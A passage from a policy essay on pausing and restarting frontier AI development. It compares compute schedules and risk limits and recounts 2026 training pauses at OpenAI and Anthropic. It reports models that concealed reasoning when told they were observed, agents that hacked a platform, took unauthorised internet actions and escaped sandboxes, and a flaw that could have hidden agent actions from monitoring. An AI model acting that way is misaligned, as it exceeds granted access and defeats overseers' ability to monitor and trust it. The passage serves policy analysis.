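All of these schedules can release compute before anyone knows how to control the resulting models. The alternative is to let companies take each step only after they have shown that it is safe. Rodriguez compares this to a builder who has to prove that a skyscraper is sound before adding more floors. Under this rule, the length of the delay depends on how hard the models are to control.

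It is hard to prove that a model is safe. She reports that Astra, a model OpenAI released in 2026, could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. The testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under a real system of checkpoints, someone outside the company would have decided whether to release it.

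The AI Futures Project would give several independent assessors the same access as employees and average their estimates of the coming risk. It acknowledges that companies would press the assessors for favourable results. It also worries that a limit on near-term risk would give companies too little reason to do safety research that helps only years later.

A risk limit has another weakness if safety research turns out to be hard. It limits the risk but leaves the dates uncertain, which is the reverse of a fixed schedule. In Gan's model, the company finishes a year late under the limit if safety research is as productive as he assumes. Some levels of capability arrive 25 months late if the research is half as productive, and 52 months late if it is a quarter as productive. In the last case, the limit raises the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, because the company keeps running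 a fairly dangerous AI model for years while it waits. Part of this comes from Gan's assumption that a company can stop advancing but can't go back. In reality, a company that failed an assessment could withdraw its newest AI model and use an older one.

A combination of these rules seems safer than any one alone. Assessors would decide whether the next step could begin, and a compute allowance would limit its size. If the assessors made a mistake, the company would advance by one small step instead of using the whole overhang.

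### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

The closest examples to a real restart come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which each interrupted parts of their own training. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI halted some reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by trial and error, after its models hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to Rodriguez, it also held back its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more safety tests. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic soon halted some reinforcement learning too, after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safeguards, as Mills and Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

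OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it suspended the training and internal use of its most capable models. Some AI work continued, because OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new offline environments for training.

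OpenAI decided for itself when its defences were good enough. A separate review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

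Anthropic's later pause affected pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. Its October filing for a stock market listing disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect model weights from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). At the end of November, Amodei said the company had moved the start of pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* adds that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work and fixed over 18,000 security issues.

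It also adopted a 14-day waiting period before a new frontier model may help build its successors. If a new generation arrives every four months, this lengthens the interval by at most about an eighth, and older models can keep doing research in the meantime. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would lengthen it by as much as three-quarters.

During Anthropic's delay, smaller-scale research continued and the company released two new models on 9 November. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when pre-training begins. METR's assessors might change that, since Anthropic agreed in October to let them examine its models and safety practices.

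These pauses were too short to teach us much about overhang. If chips double every six months and methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows by about 8% in 11 days and by about a third in six weeks. On the capability scale used earlier, a third more effective compute corresponds to about one month of ordinary progress. That would be hard to detect, since successive models differ by much more for other reasons.

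Outsiders also cannot separate the effects of the inputs, because each company interrupted only part of its training while its researchers kept working and its rivals carried on. To measure an overhang, outsiders would have to test a company's best internal model when a pause began, again at the restart and every few weeks afterwards. They would also need records of how many chips and new methods the company had gained in between. Neither company has published such measurements.
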